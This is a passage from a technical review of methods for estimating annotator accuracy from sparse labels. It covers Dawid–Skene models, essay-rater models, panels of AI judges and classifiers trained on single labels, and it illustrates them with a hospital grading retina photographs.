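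The choice of graph also changes how many labels each task can have, which affects the error even if the skills are known. Someone who knows the workers' skills would get about 5% of the answers wrong if all eleven workers label every task, but about 25% wrong if each task goes to two workers chosen at random. A higher error on the ring therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the skills were poorly estimated.

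The ring satisfies the condition of the odd-cycle theorem, but its estimates are likely to be poor because 330 tasks are far too few. The error of the gradient descent method varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on the clique. If the tasks are divided evenly among the ring's eleven pairs, each pair shares 30, and each skill product has a standard error of about 0.18. One worker has a skill of only 0.03, so that worker's products are too close to zero to measure. Without that worker, the ring becomes a chain, which has no cycle.

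In another simulation, Ma and colleagues enlarged the star from 21 workers to 91 and added noise of up to 0.2 to every product. Their method got 4.3% of labels wrong with 21 workers and 6.2% with 91. Someone who knew the workers' true skills would have got 4.3% and 5.7% wrong. These error rates are too low for a real star, where almost every task has two labels and even the best worker is wrong 10% of the time, so the final vote must have used more labels per task than the graph allows. The simulation is good evidence that noise does not accumulate as a star grows, but a hospital that used a star would get many more labels wrong than the simulation did.

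They also compared ways of weighting each pair's product. When the better workers did most of the tasks, weights proportional to the number of shared tasks gave an error of 9%, while equal weights gave 17%. When guessers did most of the tasks, both gave 33%, but weights proportional to the square of the number of shared tasks gave 55%.

The largest errors came from the sign rule, which assumes that the skills have a positive sum. Ma and colleagues drew skills from five distributions and ran each simulation ten times with 300 tasks. When most skills were positive, the method got 0.4% of the labels wrong, almost the same as with known skills. For two distributions in which most skills were negative, it got 96.7% and 98.6% wrong. Reversing all its answers would reduce these errors to 3.3% and 1.4%, close to the 3.1% and 1.3% possible with known skills, so the method had found the sizes of the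 skills but reversed their signs.

For two distributions centred on zero skill, the average errors were 60% and 42%, with standard deviations of 49 and 43 percentage points. We would expect deviations this large if about six of the ten runs in the first case and four in the second had reversed signs. Almost every run was either very good or very bad, which the averages don't show.

### Simulated essay raters with two scores per essay

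Many examinations routinely collect two labels per item. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) describes how the Praxis tests and the Test of English as a Foreign Language use two raters per essay and add a third if their scores differ by two points or more.

Lawrence DeCarlo developed the latent class signal detection model, a close relative of Dawid–Skene, for this setting. Each essay belongs to a true score class, but a rater perceives its quality with some random error. A rater's perceptions of the essays in each class form a bell-shaped curve, and neighbouring curves are a distance d apart. The rater chooses a score by comparing the perceived quality with thresholds. A rater with a large d distinguishes the classes well, and one whose thresholds are all too high is strict. With six classes, each rater has one d and five thresholds,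 or 6 parameters, compared with 30 in a full confusion matrix.

DeCarlo (2008), in *Studies of a Latent-Class Signal-Detection Model for Constructed-Response Scoring*, compared a fully crossed design, in which every rater scores every essay, with a balanced incomplete one. Park reports that the incomplete design still gave good estimates of the raters' characteristics. DeCarlo (2010), in *Studies of a Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Constructed Response Scoring*, examined unbalanced designs with 10, 20 or 45 pairs of raters. According to Park, the estimates were again good overall, but more biased for raters who scored fewer essays.

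Park simulated ten raters and 1,080 essays with two scores each, 100 times per condition. In the balanced design, each of the 45 pairs of raters scored 24 essays, so each rater scored 216. The unbalanced design used ten pairs, which scored between 20 and 250 essays each, and the raters' totals ranged from 50 to 400. In the balanced design, estimates of each rater's lowest threshold were biased by 10% to 25%, and the other estimates by under 5%. In the unbalanced design, the two raters with the fewest essays scored 50 and 60. Excluding the lowest threshold, the estimates for these raters were biased by over 6% and over 10%, compared with under 2.5% for the same raters in the balanced design.

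It is surprising that the unbalanced design worked, because its numbers of essays per pair and per rater match a ring of ten. That is an even cycle, so a two-class one-coin model could not determine the raters' skills. The essay model has much more information, with 350 free frequencies (35 from each pair's six-by-six table) for estimating only 65 parameters. But it can use these frequencies only because it assumes a particular shape for each rater's errors, and the simulated essays followed that assumption exactly.

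The usual model assumes that the classes are equally spaced, so a rater distinguishes a 1 from a 2 as easily as a 5 from a 6. In *Studies of Extensions of HRM-SDT for Constructed Responses*, Zhou (2019) tested what happens when this assumption fails, using an extended model without it that was later published in *A Latent Class Signal Detection Model for Rater Scoring* (DeCarlo and Zhou, 2020). When Zhou fitted the usual model to data simulated from the extended one, the rater effects, such as strictness, were all still detectable, but they were somewhat distorted in the balanced incomplete design. They were not distorted in the fully crossed design, so having fewer ratings per essay made the estimates more sensitive to the wrong model. With the right model, estimation was excellent in the fully crossed design but only reasonable in the incomplete one, and some parameters of the extended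 model were biased.

Rare classes were also a problem. In one of Park's simulations with four scores and the balanced design, the top class contained 3% of essays, but the model estimated it at 10.6% on average. At a hospital with few cases of severe disease, the model could similarly overestimate how common severe disease is, which would affect the probabilities it calculates for every disputed photograph.

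The choice of design had much less effect on the expected share of essays classified correctly. With an average d of 2, the share was 62% in the balanced design and 64% in the unbalanced one. Raising the average d to 4 increased these figures to 84% and 85%. Making six of the ten raters stricter or more lenient changed the share by only about two points.

Uncertainty about the classes matters if the estimates are used in a further analysis. *The Relation between Uncertainty in Latent Class Membership and Outcomes* (Cheng, 2012) simulated essay scores related to other measurements of the students, again with both designs. Treating each essay's most probable class as certain understates the standard errors. Fitting the ratings and the other measurements in a single model gave the least biased estimates, although the added measurements can also change the estimated rater parameters.

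### Benchmarks that began with many labels per item

Ma and colleagues also tested their method on five crowdsourced datasets with known answers. For RTE, workers judged whether one statement follows from another. For Temp, they judged which of two events came first, and for WSD, which meaning a word has in a sentence. Dogs contains pictures of four breeds, and Web contains search results graded for relevance. Most of the labels date from 2008 to 2012, and Ma and colleagues published the comparison in 2019.

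| Dataset | Items | Workers | Labels per item | Share of all possible labels | Majority vote error | EM with spectral start | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 800 | 164 | 10 | 6.1% | 10.3% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Temp | 462 | 76 | 10 | 13.2% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| Dogs | 807 | 109 | 10 | 9.2% | 19.6% | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| WSD | 177 | 34 | 10 | 29.5% | 0.6% | did not converge | 0.6% |
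| Web | 2,665 | 177 | 5.8 | 3.3% | 26.9% | 15.9% | 14.9% |

On Web, estimating the workers' skills removed more than 300 of about 718 errors. On Temp, the improvement over majority vote was only about six items, which could be luck. On WSD, every method that converged made one mistake in 177 items, so we can't tell from this dataset which method is best.

These datasets are sparse in a different way from the hospital's. Few of the workers labelled any given item, but each item still has about six or ten labels, so even a majority vote is a fairly good starting point. Many groups of three workers also have an item in common, which creates odd cycles without planning. The benchmarks show that estimated skills can improve a vote among many people of mixed ability, but they are weaker evidence about combining two opinions from trained experts.

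The differences among good Dawid–Skene methods are also small with this many labels. Plain EM, starting from a majority vote, had an error of 7.3% on RTE when Ibrahim and Fu ran it. Karger and colleagues' method had an error of 40% on RTE and 43% on Web, far worse than majority vote. They designed it for random regular assignment, and assignment in real crowds is much less regular.

Missing comparisons can also cause large errors if a method handles them badly. On RTE, where most pairs of workers share no items, Ibrahim and Fu's factorisation method got 48.8% of the answers wrong when they left the missing co-occurrence tables unfilled, and 7.3% when they filled them in with their robust method.

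Ma and colleagues then removed overlap from the two-class datasets, RTE and Temp. Starting with the worker who had the most partners, they deleted random edges of the overlap graph until no worker had more than a chosen number of partners. They repeated this 50 times for each limit. Their method's error rose gradually, while an iteratively weighted majority vote did poorly because the votes it relied on were no longer reliable. However, deleting edges also deleted labels, and sometimes whole items, so part of the increase would have occurred however the remaining labels were arranged. A better test for the hospital's purposes would keep two labels per item and vary only which experts are paired.

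### When Dawid–Skene fails to beat a majority vote

Knowing who is more accurate does not always change the answer. Suppose three specialists with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 label a photograph, and the classes are equally common. The odds that each is right are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the two weaker specialists agree with each other and disagree with the best one, their combined odds of 16 to 1 outweigh the best specialist's 9 to 1, so their label is more likely to be right. The best rule is therefore a majority vote, which is right 92.8% of the time. The best specialist would need an accuracy above 94% to outweigh the other two.

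Estimation errors can still lower accuracy in this example. If a method wrongly estimates that one of the weaker specialists is perfect, it will adopt that specialist's label in every disagreement and be right only 80% of the time. With this panel, Dawid–Skene therefore cannot beat a majority vote and could be almost 13 points less accurate. The potential improvement over a majority vote is much larger when a panel contains guessers or people who are reliably wrong.

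Ibrahim and Fu found a case where plain EM did much worse than majority vote. They trained ten different classifiers on part of a dataset of credit decisions and used them as annotators for the other 540 items. This gave them real errors from annotators of varying quality and let them control how many labels each item had. They averaged the results over 20 trials.

| Average labels per item | Majority vote | Plain EM | EM with spectral start | Ibrahim and Fu |
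|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 18.2% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| about 4.8 | 16.0% | 26.2% | 14.2% | 14.0% |
| about 6.4 | 14.8% | 14.0% | 14.0% | 13.7% |

The error of 44.5% most likely arose because a majority vote over about three labels per item was a poor starting guess at the true classes, and EM settled at a bad local maximum. EM did well on the same labels from a better starting guess, so the model itself was not the cause. Poor overlap cannot explain the error either, because every pair of classifiers shared about 49 items, which made the overlap graph complete.

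No single starting guess is always reliable, though. On a dataset of board-game positions with three classes, the spectral start gave errors of 64% to 72%, compared with 34% for plain EM and 37% to 38% for majority vote. On a dataset of car ratings in which 70% of the pairwise tables were missing, the error was 44% for majority vote, 30% for plain EM and 24% for Ibrahim and Fu's robust method. Running EM from several starting guesses takes little compute, and large differences between the results indicate that the answer depends on the start. The solution with the highest likelihood isn't always the best, as Rozza and colleagues found with their panel of small language models.

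### Small evaluation sets scored by AI judges

Confusion matrices can also fail when there are too few items, even if every annotator labels all of them. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) studied this problem in panels of AI judges, which score the output of other AI systems. Five AI models scored every item in three datasets that also had human ratings: 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 machine translations (WMT22).

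AGORA resembles DeCarlo's essay model but treats quality as a continuous scale instead of a set of classes. On a five-point scale, it describes each judge with one parameter for sensitivity to quality and four thresholds, whereas a confusion matrix has 25 cells. Ahn compared the combined scores with the human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The small-set results below are averages over 50 random subsets of 50 items each.

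| Benchmark | Items | Plain mean | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
| SummEval | 50 | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| Topical-Chat | 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Topical-Chat | 50 | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| WMT22 | 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| WMT22 | 50 | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

On SummEval, Dawid–Skene is clearly better than a plain mean with the full set of items but barely better with 50. Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five judges from a pool of 14 models. With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse on average than the plain mean on all three benchmarks. With 200 items, it did slightly better on two and about the same on the third.

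With 50 items and 25 cells, each cell has an average of two ratings. On SummEval, 86% of the cells had fewer than five ratings with 50 items, compared with 25% for the full set. The number of classes therefore matters as much as the number of items. A specialist who sorts 100 retinas into healthy and diseased provides an average of 25 labels per cell, but only four when grading them on a five-point scale.

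AGORA's advantage could come from having fewer parameters or from taking into account that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Dawid–Skene, as Ahn ran it, treated the ratings as unordered classes. A third method, MACE, helps to separate these explanations because it also ignores the order of the ratings but has fewer parameters. It describes each judge by a level of competence and a habit of guessing instead of a full confusion matrix. On SummEval, MACE scored 0.546 with 50 items, compared with 0.529 for Dawid–Skene, but on the full set it scored 0.533, compared with 0.555. The other two benchmarks showed the same pattern. A simpler description of each judge is more accurate when data are scarce, even if it is too simple for a large dataset.

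The result also depends on how much the judges vary in quality. Ahn added up to eight judges that scored items at random to panels of five or seven, again with 50 summaries. The plain mean fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene from 0.533 to 0.469, while AGORA stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. Dawid–Skene did about as well as the mean when the judges were similar and better when many scored at random, even with so few items.

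The labels roughly indicate how uneven a panel is. Ahn calculated each judge's average correlation with the others and divided the standard deviation of these averages by their mean. Across 60 random panels, AGORA's gain over the plain mean had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.73 on SummEval and 0.61 on Topical-Chat. The hospital could do a similar check before deciding whether to weight its specialists, though judges can also agree because they share errors.

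AGORA's gains are consistent but mostly small, and the human ratings used as the reference standard contain errors. The experiment used small datasets in which every judge scored every item. A hospital with two labels per photograph has less information per item for estimating its specialists' error rates.

### Pooling information across experts

Another way to deal with thin data is to keep the confusion matrices but estimate the experts' error rates together. Carpenter (2011) did this with crowdsourced judgments of whether documents were relevant to a search, extending Dawid and Skene's model to designs in which people label different subsets of the documents. Carpenter gave each person their own sensitivity and specificity but treated these as draws from a common distribution, estimated from the whole crowd. This approach, called partial pooling, pulls each person's estimates toward the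 group average, most strongly for people with few labels.

Suppose the hospital's specialists have an average sensitivity of 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between them. If sensitivities follow a beta distribution, a common choice for probabilities, this information affects the estimate for a new specialist as much as 50 additional diseased retinas, 42.5 of them correctly identified. If the new specialist has labelled five diseased retinas and identified them all, their own record gives a sensitivity of 1, but the pooled estimate is (5 + 42.5) / (5 + 50), or about 0.86.

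The difference matters most when experts disagree. If EM estimates the newcomer's sensitivity as exactly 1, one "healthy" label from the newcomer makes the probability of disease zero, however many colleagues disagree. EM then counts that photograph as healthy, so its estimate of the newcomer's sensitivity stays at 1. With the pooled estimate and a specificity of 0.9, the same label divides the odds of disease by between six and seven, so two good colleagues can still outweigh it.

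Even if the hospital knew which retinas were diseased, an estimate from five of them alone would have a typical error of 16 percentage points. Pooling would reduce this to just under 5 points. With 200 diseased retinas, pooling would only reduce the error from 2.5 points to 2.2. Each of the hospital's twelve specialists labels 100 photographs, of which perhaps 30 are diseased, and pooling would reduce the typical error from 6.5 points to 4. All these errors would be larger if the hospital didn't know which retinas were diseased.

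Pooling makes estimates less accurate for experts who really are unusual. A specialist with a sensitivity of 0.6 who catches three of five diseased retinas gets a pooled estimate of 0.83, which hides a serious problem. Once the specialist has caught 120 of 200, the estimate is 0.65. The hospital should therefore report how uncertain each estimate is and give more shared photographs to anyone whose early record looks poor.

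Benchmark evidence for the size of the benefit is still limited. Ahn compared AGORA with and without a prior that shrinks each judge's sensitivity toward zero, rather than toward the average, by an amount estimated from the whole panel. On the full datasets, the prior raised the correlation by 0.003 on SummEval and 0.008 on Topical-Chat. After two judges with reversed scores were added to the panel, the gains were 0.008 and 0.017.

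Pooling also can't fix a bad overlap graph. If every photograph goes to one senior and one junior, a model built on the assumption that experts are similar will tend to estimate that they are all equally accurate, possibly with narrow margins of error.

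## Experiments with one label per item and a trained classifier

When only one specialist labels each photograph, the hospital can compare that label with a classifier's prediction instead of a second specialist's label. The classifier learns from all the specialists' labels and can predict what a typical specialist would say about a photograph, because retinas with the same disease tend to look alike.

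### Adding a classifier to the Dawid–Skene model

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) added a classifier to the Dawid–Skene model for radiologists who judge possible tumours. The classifier computes a prior probability for each item from its features, replacing the single prevalence used for all items. EM alternates as before, but the maximisation step also retrains the classifier on the current class probabilities.

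The classifier's prediction then counts as one more vote. Suppose it gives a retina a 30% probability of disease, and a specialist with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 answers "diseased". The odds of disease are (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.2) = 1.93, which is a probability of 66%.

The joint model worked well when each item had several labels. Raykar and colleagues tested it on 75 breast lesions with ratings from four radiologists and true classes from biopsies. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The joint model scored 0.88, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on the majority vote and 0.91 for one trained on the biopsy results.

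With one label per item, the joint model gets stuck in the same way as plain EM. The first maximisation step estimates that every specialist is perfectly accurate, so the classifier's predictions no longer affect the inferred labels. Capping the estimates would help only a little. Rozza and colleagues keep every estimated accuracy in their model between 0.02 and 0.98, but with two classes, a label from an annotator with 98% estimated accuracy still outweighs the classifier unless the classifier favours the other class by more than 49 to 1.

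### The algorithm of Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar

Khetan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring each worker against the classifier's predictions alone, rather than against a probability that already includes the worker's own label. With one label per item, their algorithm has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Use it to predict the class of every training item.
3. Treat the predictions as the true classes, and estimate each worker's confusion matrix by counting.
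4. Use Bayes' theorem to turn each label into class probabilities, given the confusion matrix of the worker who chose it.
5. Retrain the classifier, counting each item partly toward each class in proportion to these probabilities.

Steps 2 to 5 can repeat, but training the classifier twice was enough in their experiments. If the classes are equally common, a "diseased" label from a specialist with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80 counts in step 5 as 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 of a diseased retina and 0.18 of a healthy one. A label from someone who guesses counts as half of each, so it doesn't favor either class.

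The third step works only if the classifier does not reproduce the workers' mistakes. A large neural network can memorise its training labels. Its predictions then match every worker's labels, and the algorithm again estimates that every worker is perfect. Random mistakes are hard to learn without memorising them, because they follow no pattern in the photographs.

Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of photographs and its errors are independent of the specialists' errors. A specialist who is 90% accurate then agrees with it on 82% of photographs, and one who guesses agrees on 50%. The algorithm can easily tell the two apart, but it estimates the better specialist's accuracy at 82%. If retraining raises the classifier's accuracy to 95%, that estimate rises to 86%. The classifier is in effect the centre of a star-shaped overlap graph, so the hospital can rank the specialists but can't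 measure their accuracy. Khetan and colleagues get actual accuracies by assuming that the classifier is nearly perfect.

### When labelling once is best

Their theorem covers two classes that are known to be equally common. It assumes that

- workers receive items at random, and their errors depend only on an item's true class,
- some classifier of the chosen type can predict the true classes almost perfectly,
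- each worker labels many items, and
- each training and estimation step uses fresh items.

Under these conditions, the algorithm finds a classifier close to the best available one and estimates every confusion matrix accurately. The guarantee is very conservative and requires at least about 470,000 labels for twelve specialists and 95% confidence.

The theorem also bears on whether to label more items or to label the same items again. With a budget of N labels and r labels per item, there are N / r items to train on. Khetan and colleagues' upper bound on the classifier's additional error is proportional to

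√r / ((1 − 2β)√N)

where β is the average probability that an item's labels leave on the wrong class. Raising r lowers β but also reduces the number of items. For workers who all have the same known accuracy, 1 − 2β is the square of their skill when r is 1. Leaving out √N, the bound is proportional to these values:

| Worker accuracy | One label per item | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
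| 90% | 1.56 | 1.81 | 1.93 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 5.13 | 4.67 |

When accuracy is 0.825 or more, the upper bound on error is lowest with one label per item, so Khetan and colleagues conclude that labelling each item once is optimal. However, they compare upper bounds, and the actual errors could rank differently. The comparison also assumes that extra unlabelled items cost nothing and that the aim is a good classifier, so it doesn't address the needs of a hospital that wants correct labels for 600 particular photographs.

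### Simulated workers and real annotations

Khetan and colleagues' first experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. They simulated 100 workers, each of whom was either always right or guessed at random, and trained a network on 50,000 of the pictures. With one label per picture, the algorithm did almost as well as a version that used the workers' true confusion matrices. Its advantage over other methods was smaller in a harder simulation, where workers were reliable on some classes and guessed on the others.

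They then fixed the total number of labels and varied how many each picture received, with a 20% chance that a worker was reliable. Labelling each picture once gave the lowest error, although only about 28% of the labels were correct. This is far below the threshold of 0.825, but the theorem doesn't cover ten classes. The simulated errors were also easy to overcome because guesses were spread evenly across the classes, so the right class received about 28% of the labels and each wrong class only 8%. A network that learns the most common label for each kind of picture therefore learns the right one.

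The ImageNet experiment used 1,000 simulated workers and a budget of 1.2 million labels, and varied the number of labels per picture from one to nine. One label per picture was again best. ImageNet had 1,000 classes, but each worker confused a class with at most nine others, because about 1,200 labels per worker were too few to estimate a full confusion matrix.

Only the experiment on MS-COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes, used real annotators. About nine workers per picture had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in it. Khetan and colleagues trained on 35,000 pictures and measured F1, which combines the share of objects reported by the classifier that are present with the share of present objects that it reports.

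| Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.433 |
| EM | 0.447 |
| Khetan and colleagues | 0.451 |
| COCO's final annotations | 0.512 |

These scores are based on all nine labels per picture, so they don't test learning from single labels. The improvement over EM is only 0.004 and is reported without a margin of error. The reference standard came from the same crowdsourcing effort, so it may contain some of the workers' mistakes. In a separate comparison with 35,000 labels in total, one label on each of 35,000 pictures gave better results than up to seven labels on fewer pictures. This is the best evidence that the label-once result holds for real people, but it measures the classifier, not the estimates of the workers' accuracy.

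### Retests with more systematic mistakes

Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, retested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with four simulated annotators. One guessed part of the time, one confused similar things such as cats and dogs, one confused neighbouring classes, and one had the class names mixed up. On average, 45% of their labels were correct. Tanno and colleagues' own method trains the network and all the confusion matrices together by gradient descent. When several explanations fit the labels, it favours the one in which the annotators are less accurate.

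| Method | Accuracy with one label per picture | Accuracy with four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tanno and colleagues | 77.7% | 81.2% |
| The same without the extra rule | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| One confusion matrix for everyone | 59.9% | 68.8% |
| Khetan and colleagues | 56.0% | 73.3% |
| EM in the style of Raykar and colleagues | 53.4% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary network | 36.0% | 52.3% |

With one label per picture, Khetan and colleagues' algorithm did slightly worse than a method that ignores who chose each label. This is probably because these annotators' mistakes, unlike random guesses, follow patterns that a network can learn.

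Raykar-style EM does poorly because of how it searches for the maximum likelihood, not because of the joint model. With one label per picture, Tanno and colleagues' method without its extra rule maximises the same likelihood and is 23 points more accurate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the EM version estimated that every annotator was perfect, as expected. It should then be equivalent to an ordinary network, yet on CIFAR-10 it was 17 points better than one, so training details evidently matter a great deal in these comparisons.

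### What item features can identify

Even with unlimited photographs, a classifier trained on one label per photograph leaves the specialists' accuracies ambiguous. Suppose two specialists have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, and one kind of photograph always shows disease. The specialists call these photographs diseased 90% and 80% of the time. The same frequencies arise if only 90% of these photographs show disease, the first specialist is perfect and the second has an accuracy of 0.875. If the remaining photographs always show healthy retinas, the same reasoning applies to them, and both explanations fit the labels equally well. The ratio of the specialists' skills (twice the accuracy minus one) is 4 to 3 in both explanations, as expected for a star graph.

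Tanno and colleagues choose the explanation in which the annotators are least accurate. They prove that this choice is correct if the best explanation has a perfect classifier and if, averaged over annotators, each label is more probable for items of its own class than for items of any other class. In the MNIST simulations, all the methods deteriorated sharply once the annotators were too inaccurate to meet the second condition.

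*Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023) gives conditions on the items and annotators that resolve the ambiguity. An anchor point is an item whose features leave no doubt about its class. If every class has a near-perfect anchor point and a near-perfect class specialist, enough labels determine both the classifier and the confusion matrices to within a small error. With unlimited data, specialists are unnecessary if the items' class probabilities are sufficiently scattered, in the same geometric sense as for annotators, and one chooses the solution whose predictions are most spread out. For two classes, the scattering condition requires an anchor point in each class, and the chosen solution is again the one with the least accurate annotators that fit the data.

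The rule assumes that the anchor points, the clearest photographs, leave no doubt about the correct label. If even these photographs leave a 10% doubt, the rule attributes that doubt to specialist error, and a specialist with an accuracy of 0.9 appears to have an accuracy of 0.82.

These proofs don't require annotators to be conditionally independent, because the method compares each annotator with the features, not with other annotators. Two specialists who copied each other's random mistakes would cause no bias. However, the proofs do require each annotator's error rates to be the same for all items of a class, so they don't cover annotators who make more mistakes on the harder items in a class.

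Ibrahim and colleagues tested the methods with classifiers as annotators, deliberately training them on little data. In one test, five classifiers each labelled a random tenth of 10,000 items. About four fifths of the labelled items had exactly one label.

| Method | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 87.2% | 83.7% |
| The same without the spread rule | 60.3% | 73.0% |
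| Tanno and colleagues | 64.5% | 72.2% |
| Network trained on the majority vote | 83.1% | 71.6% |
| Khetan and colleagues | 26.9% | 38.6% |

The spread rule made a large difference here, whereas Tanno and colleagues' rule had added only about one point on CIFAR-10. Khetan and colleagues' algorithm did far worse than simply training on the labels. But on music recordings labelled by crowd workers, it was the best of ten methods, at 69.0% compared with 63.4% for the majority vote. Both retests also come from researchers proposing a competing method. The hospital should therefore check any of these algorithms on some photographs with known answers before relying on it.

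Newer methods allow error rates to vary between items. One of them, COINNet, described in the 2024 review by Ibrahim and colleagues, treats this variation as occasional outliers and provably recovers the classifier with at least two annotators. On ImageNet-15N, a set of human-labelled pictures, it reached 93.7%, compared with 68.4% for Tanno and colleagues' method. The proof depends on the outliers being rare, so it doesn't cover a type of item that most experts regularly get wrong.

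### When the classifier learns the experts' mistake

Suppose 70% of the hospital's photographs show healthy retinas, 20% ordinary disease and 10% an early form of the disease. Eleven of the twelve specialists call the early form healthy 90% of the time. The twelfth has learned to recognise it and calls it diseased 90% of the time. On all other photographs, every specialist is right 95% of the time.

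If each photograph goes to one specialist at random, 83% of the labels on early disease are "healthy". The classifier therefore learns to call early disease healthy. Even if it is right about everything else, Khetan and colleagues' third step gives these estimates:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | True sensitivity | Estimated sensitivity | True specificity | Estimated specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
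| Each of the eleven | 86.5% | 94.5% | 67% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| The twelfth | 94.5% | 86.5% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 84% |

The estimated accuracies are exactly reversed. The best specialist seems to raise too many false alarms, while the others' missed cases count as correct. Reweighting makes the problem worse, because a "diseased" label from the twelfth specialist now puts a weight of only 0.60 on disease, compared with 0.81 for the same label from a colleague. The average weight on disease for early cases falls from 17% to 13%, so the retrained classifier is even more confident that they are healthy. Adding more photographs would make the estimates more precise without correcting them.

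The hospital could notice a problem by checking where the disagreements occur. Two thirds of the twelfth specialist's disagreements with the classifier are on early disease, which makes up only a tenth of the photographs. Random slips would be spread more evenly. But the hospital couldn't tell from this pattern whether the specialist or the classifier is right.

A common mistake does less harm if the right label is still the most frequent. In this example, the classifier would learn to recognise early disease if at least seven of the twelve specialists did. Tanno and colleagues found a similar case in real ultrasound images of the heart, which six sonographers and two non-experts had sorted into six views. Their method detected a confusion between two views that was common even among the experts. However, their reference standard was the agreement of three more experienced sonographers, so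 the test could not reveal a mistake that those three shared.

### Language models as the second opinion

A language model that reads or views the items can also provide a second opinion. Unlike a classifier trained on the panel's labels, it doesn't learn the panel's mistakes from those labels, though it may have learned the same mistakes from other human writing and labels.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a test in which two groups of three people classified documents, with 575 documents per group. Every person agreed more with two language models than with the other people. If all errors were independent, this would suggest the models were more accurate than the people. It could also happen if the models tend to make the mistakes people make most often.

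Two language models and one specialist per photograph would form a triangle in the overlap graph, but the triangle formula solves the problem of single labels only if the models' errors are independent. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) cautions that agreement among models doesn't imply independent errors. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60, compared with 0.17 between human readers. Each model agreed much less with a human than with the other model, so the hospital could easily mistake the models' shared tendencies for accuracy.

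A model may also use the labels differently from people. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) replaced a language model with a human annotator because the model had used only three of the five available labels in 50 judgments. An annotator who never uses a label has a confusion matrix that isn't invertible, so methods that invert co-occurrence tables can't use that annotator as a link between others.

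The model's confidence might help find anchor points. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), people generally agreed more on texts where a language model concentrated its probability on one label, though the pattern was less consistent on a second dataset. But people also agree when they share a mistake. In the early disease example, a confident model and a nearly unanimous panel could both be wrong.

A safer approach is to check a random sample against a trusted reference. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* describes design-based supervised learning, which uses such a sample to correct statistics computed from machine labels. In a random sample of 100 photographs with confirmed diagnoses, about ten would show early disease, and the hospital's classifier would miss all of them.

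## Records of real expert panels

When nobody has a confirmed diagnosis, developers of medical AI usually check graders against other graders. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing AI systems that read eye images. A single grader labelled 17% of the datasets, two graders labelled 26%, and three or more labelled 25%; the developers of the rest did not specify the number. Real records usually lack at least one of the three things needed for a full test of a Dawid–Skene model on experts: labels from many experts, estimates of their accuracy, and a better standard for scoring those same experts.

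### An output for each doctor

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Who Said What*, trained a neural network on 126,522 photographs of retinas. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded the photographs on a five-step scale for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. Guan and colleagues individually modelled the 30 doctors who had each graded at least 1,000 photographs and merged the others into one composite, giving 31 modelled doctors.

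Most of the photographs came from a collection with three to seven grades per photograph. Even with three grades per photograph, a pair of doctors would have graded about 265 of the same photographs on average, and the overlap graph would contain many triangles. A Dawid–Skene model should therefore be identifiable here, at least for the doctors who graded more photographs.

Two doctors gave a photograph the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw a photograph again repeated the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. If the doctors are equally skilled, the one-coin model with five classes implies an accuracy of about 73% from the first figure and 84% from the second. Differences in skill would have to be implausibly large to explain this gap, so doctors evidently repeat some of their own mistakes. A second reading by the same doctor therefore adds less information than a reading by a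 colleague. Dawid and Skene's model treated three readings by one anaesthetist as independent ratings, whereas Guan and colleagues combined a doctor's repeated grades into one.

Their network has shared layers that process the photograph, followed by a separate output for each doctor. Training has two stages:

1. Each output learns to predict its own doctor's grades. A photograph affects only the outputs of the doctors who graded it.
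2. The outputs stay fixed while the network learns one weight per doctor. If doctors 3 and 8 graded a photograph, the target is the average of their grades, and the prediction is the weighted average of the other 29 outputs.

For a new photograph, the network combines all 31 predicted opinions using these weights. Three retina specialists had graded all 3,547 photographs in the test set and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Guan and colleagues trained each network ten times and averaged the results.

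| Method | Error on the five grades | Error on "moderate or worse" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, trained on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% | 9.92% |
| Baseline, trained on labels from EM | 23.74% | 10.12% |
| One output per doctor, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% |
| The same, with one confusion matrix for all doctors | 22.76% | 10.24% |
| One output per doctor, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% |
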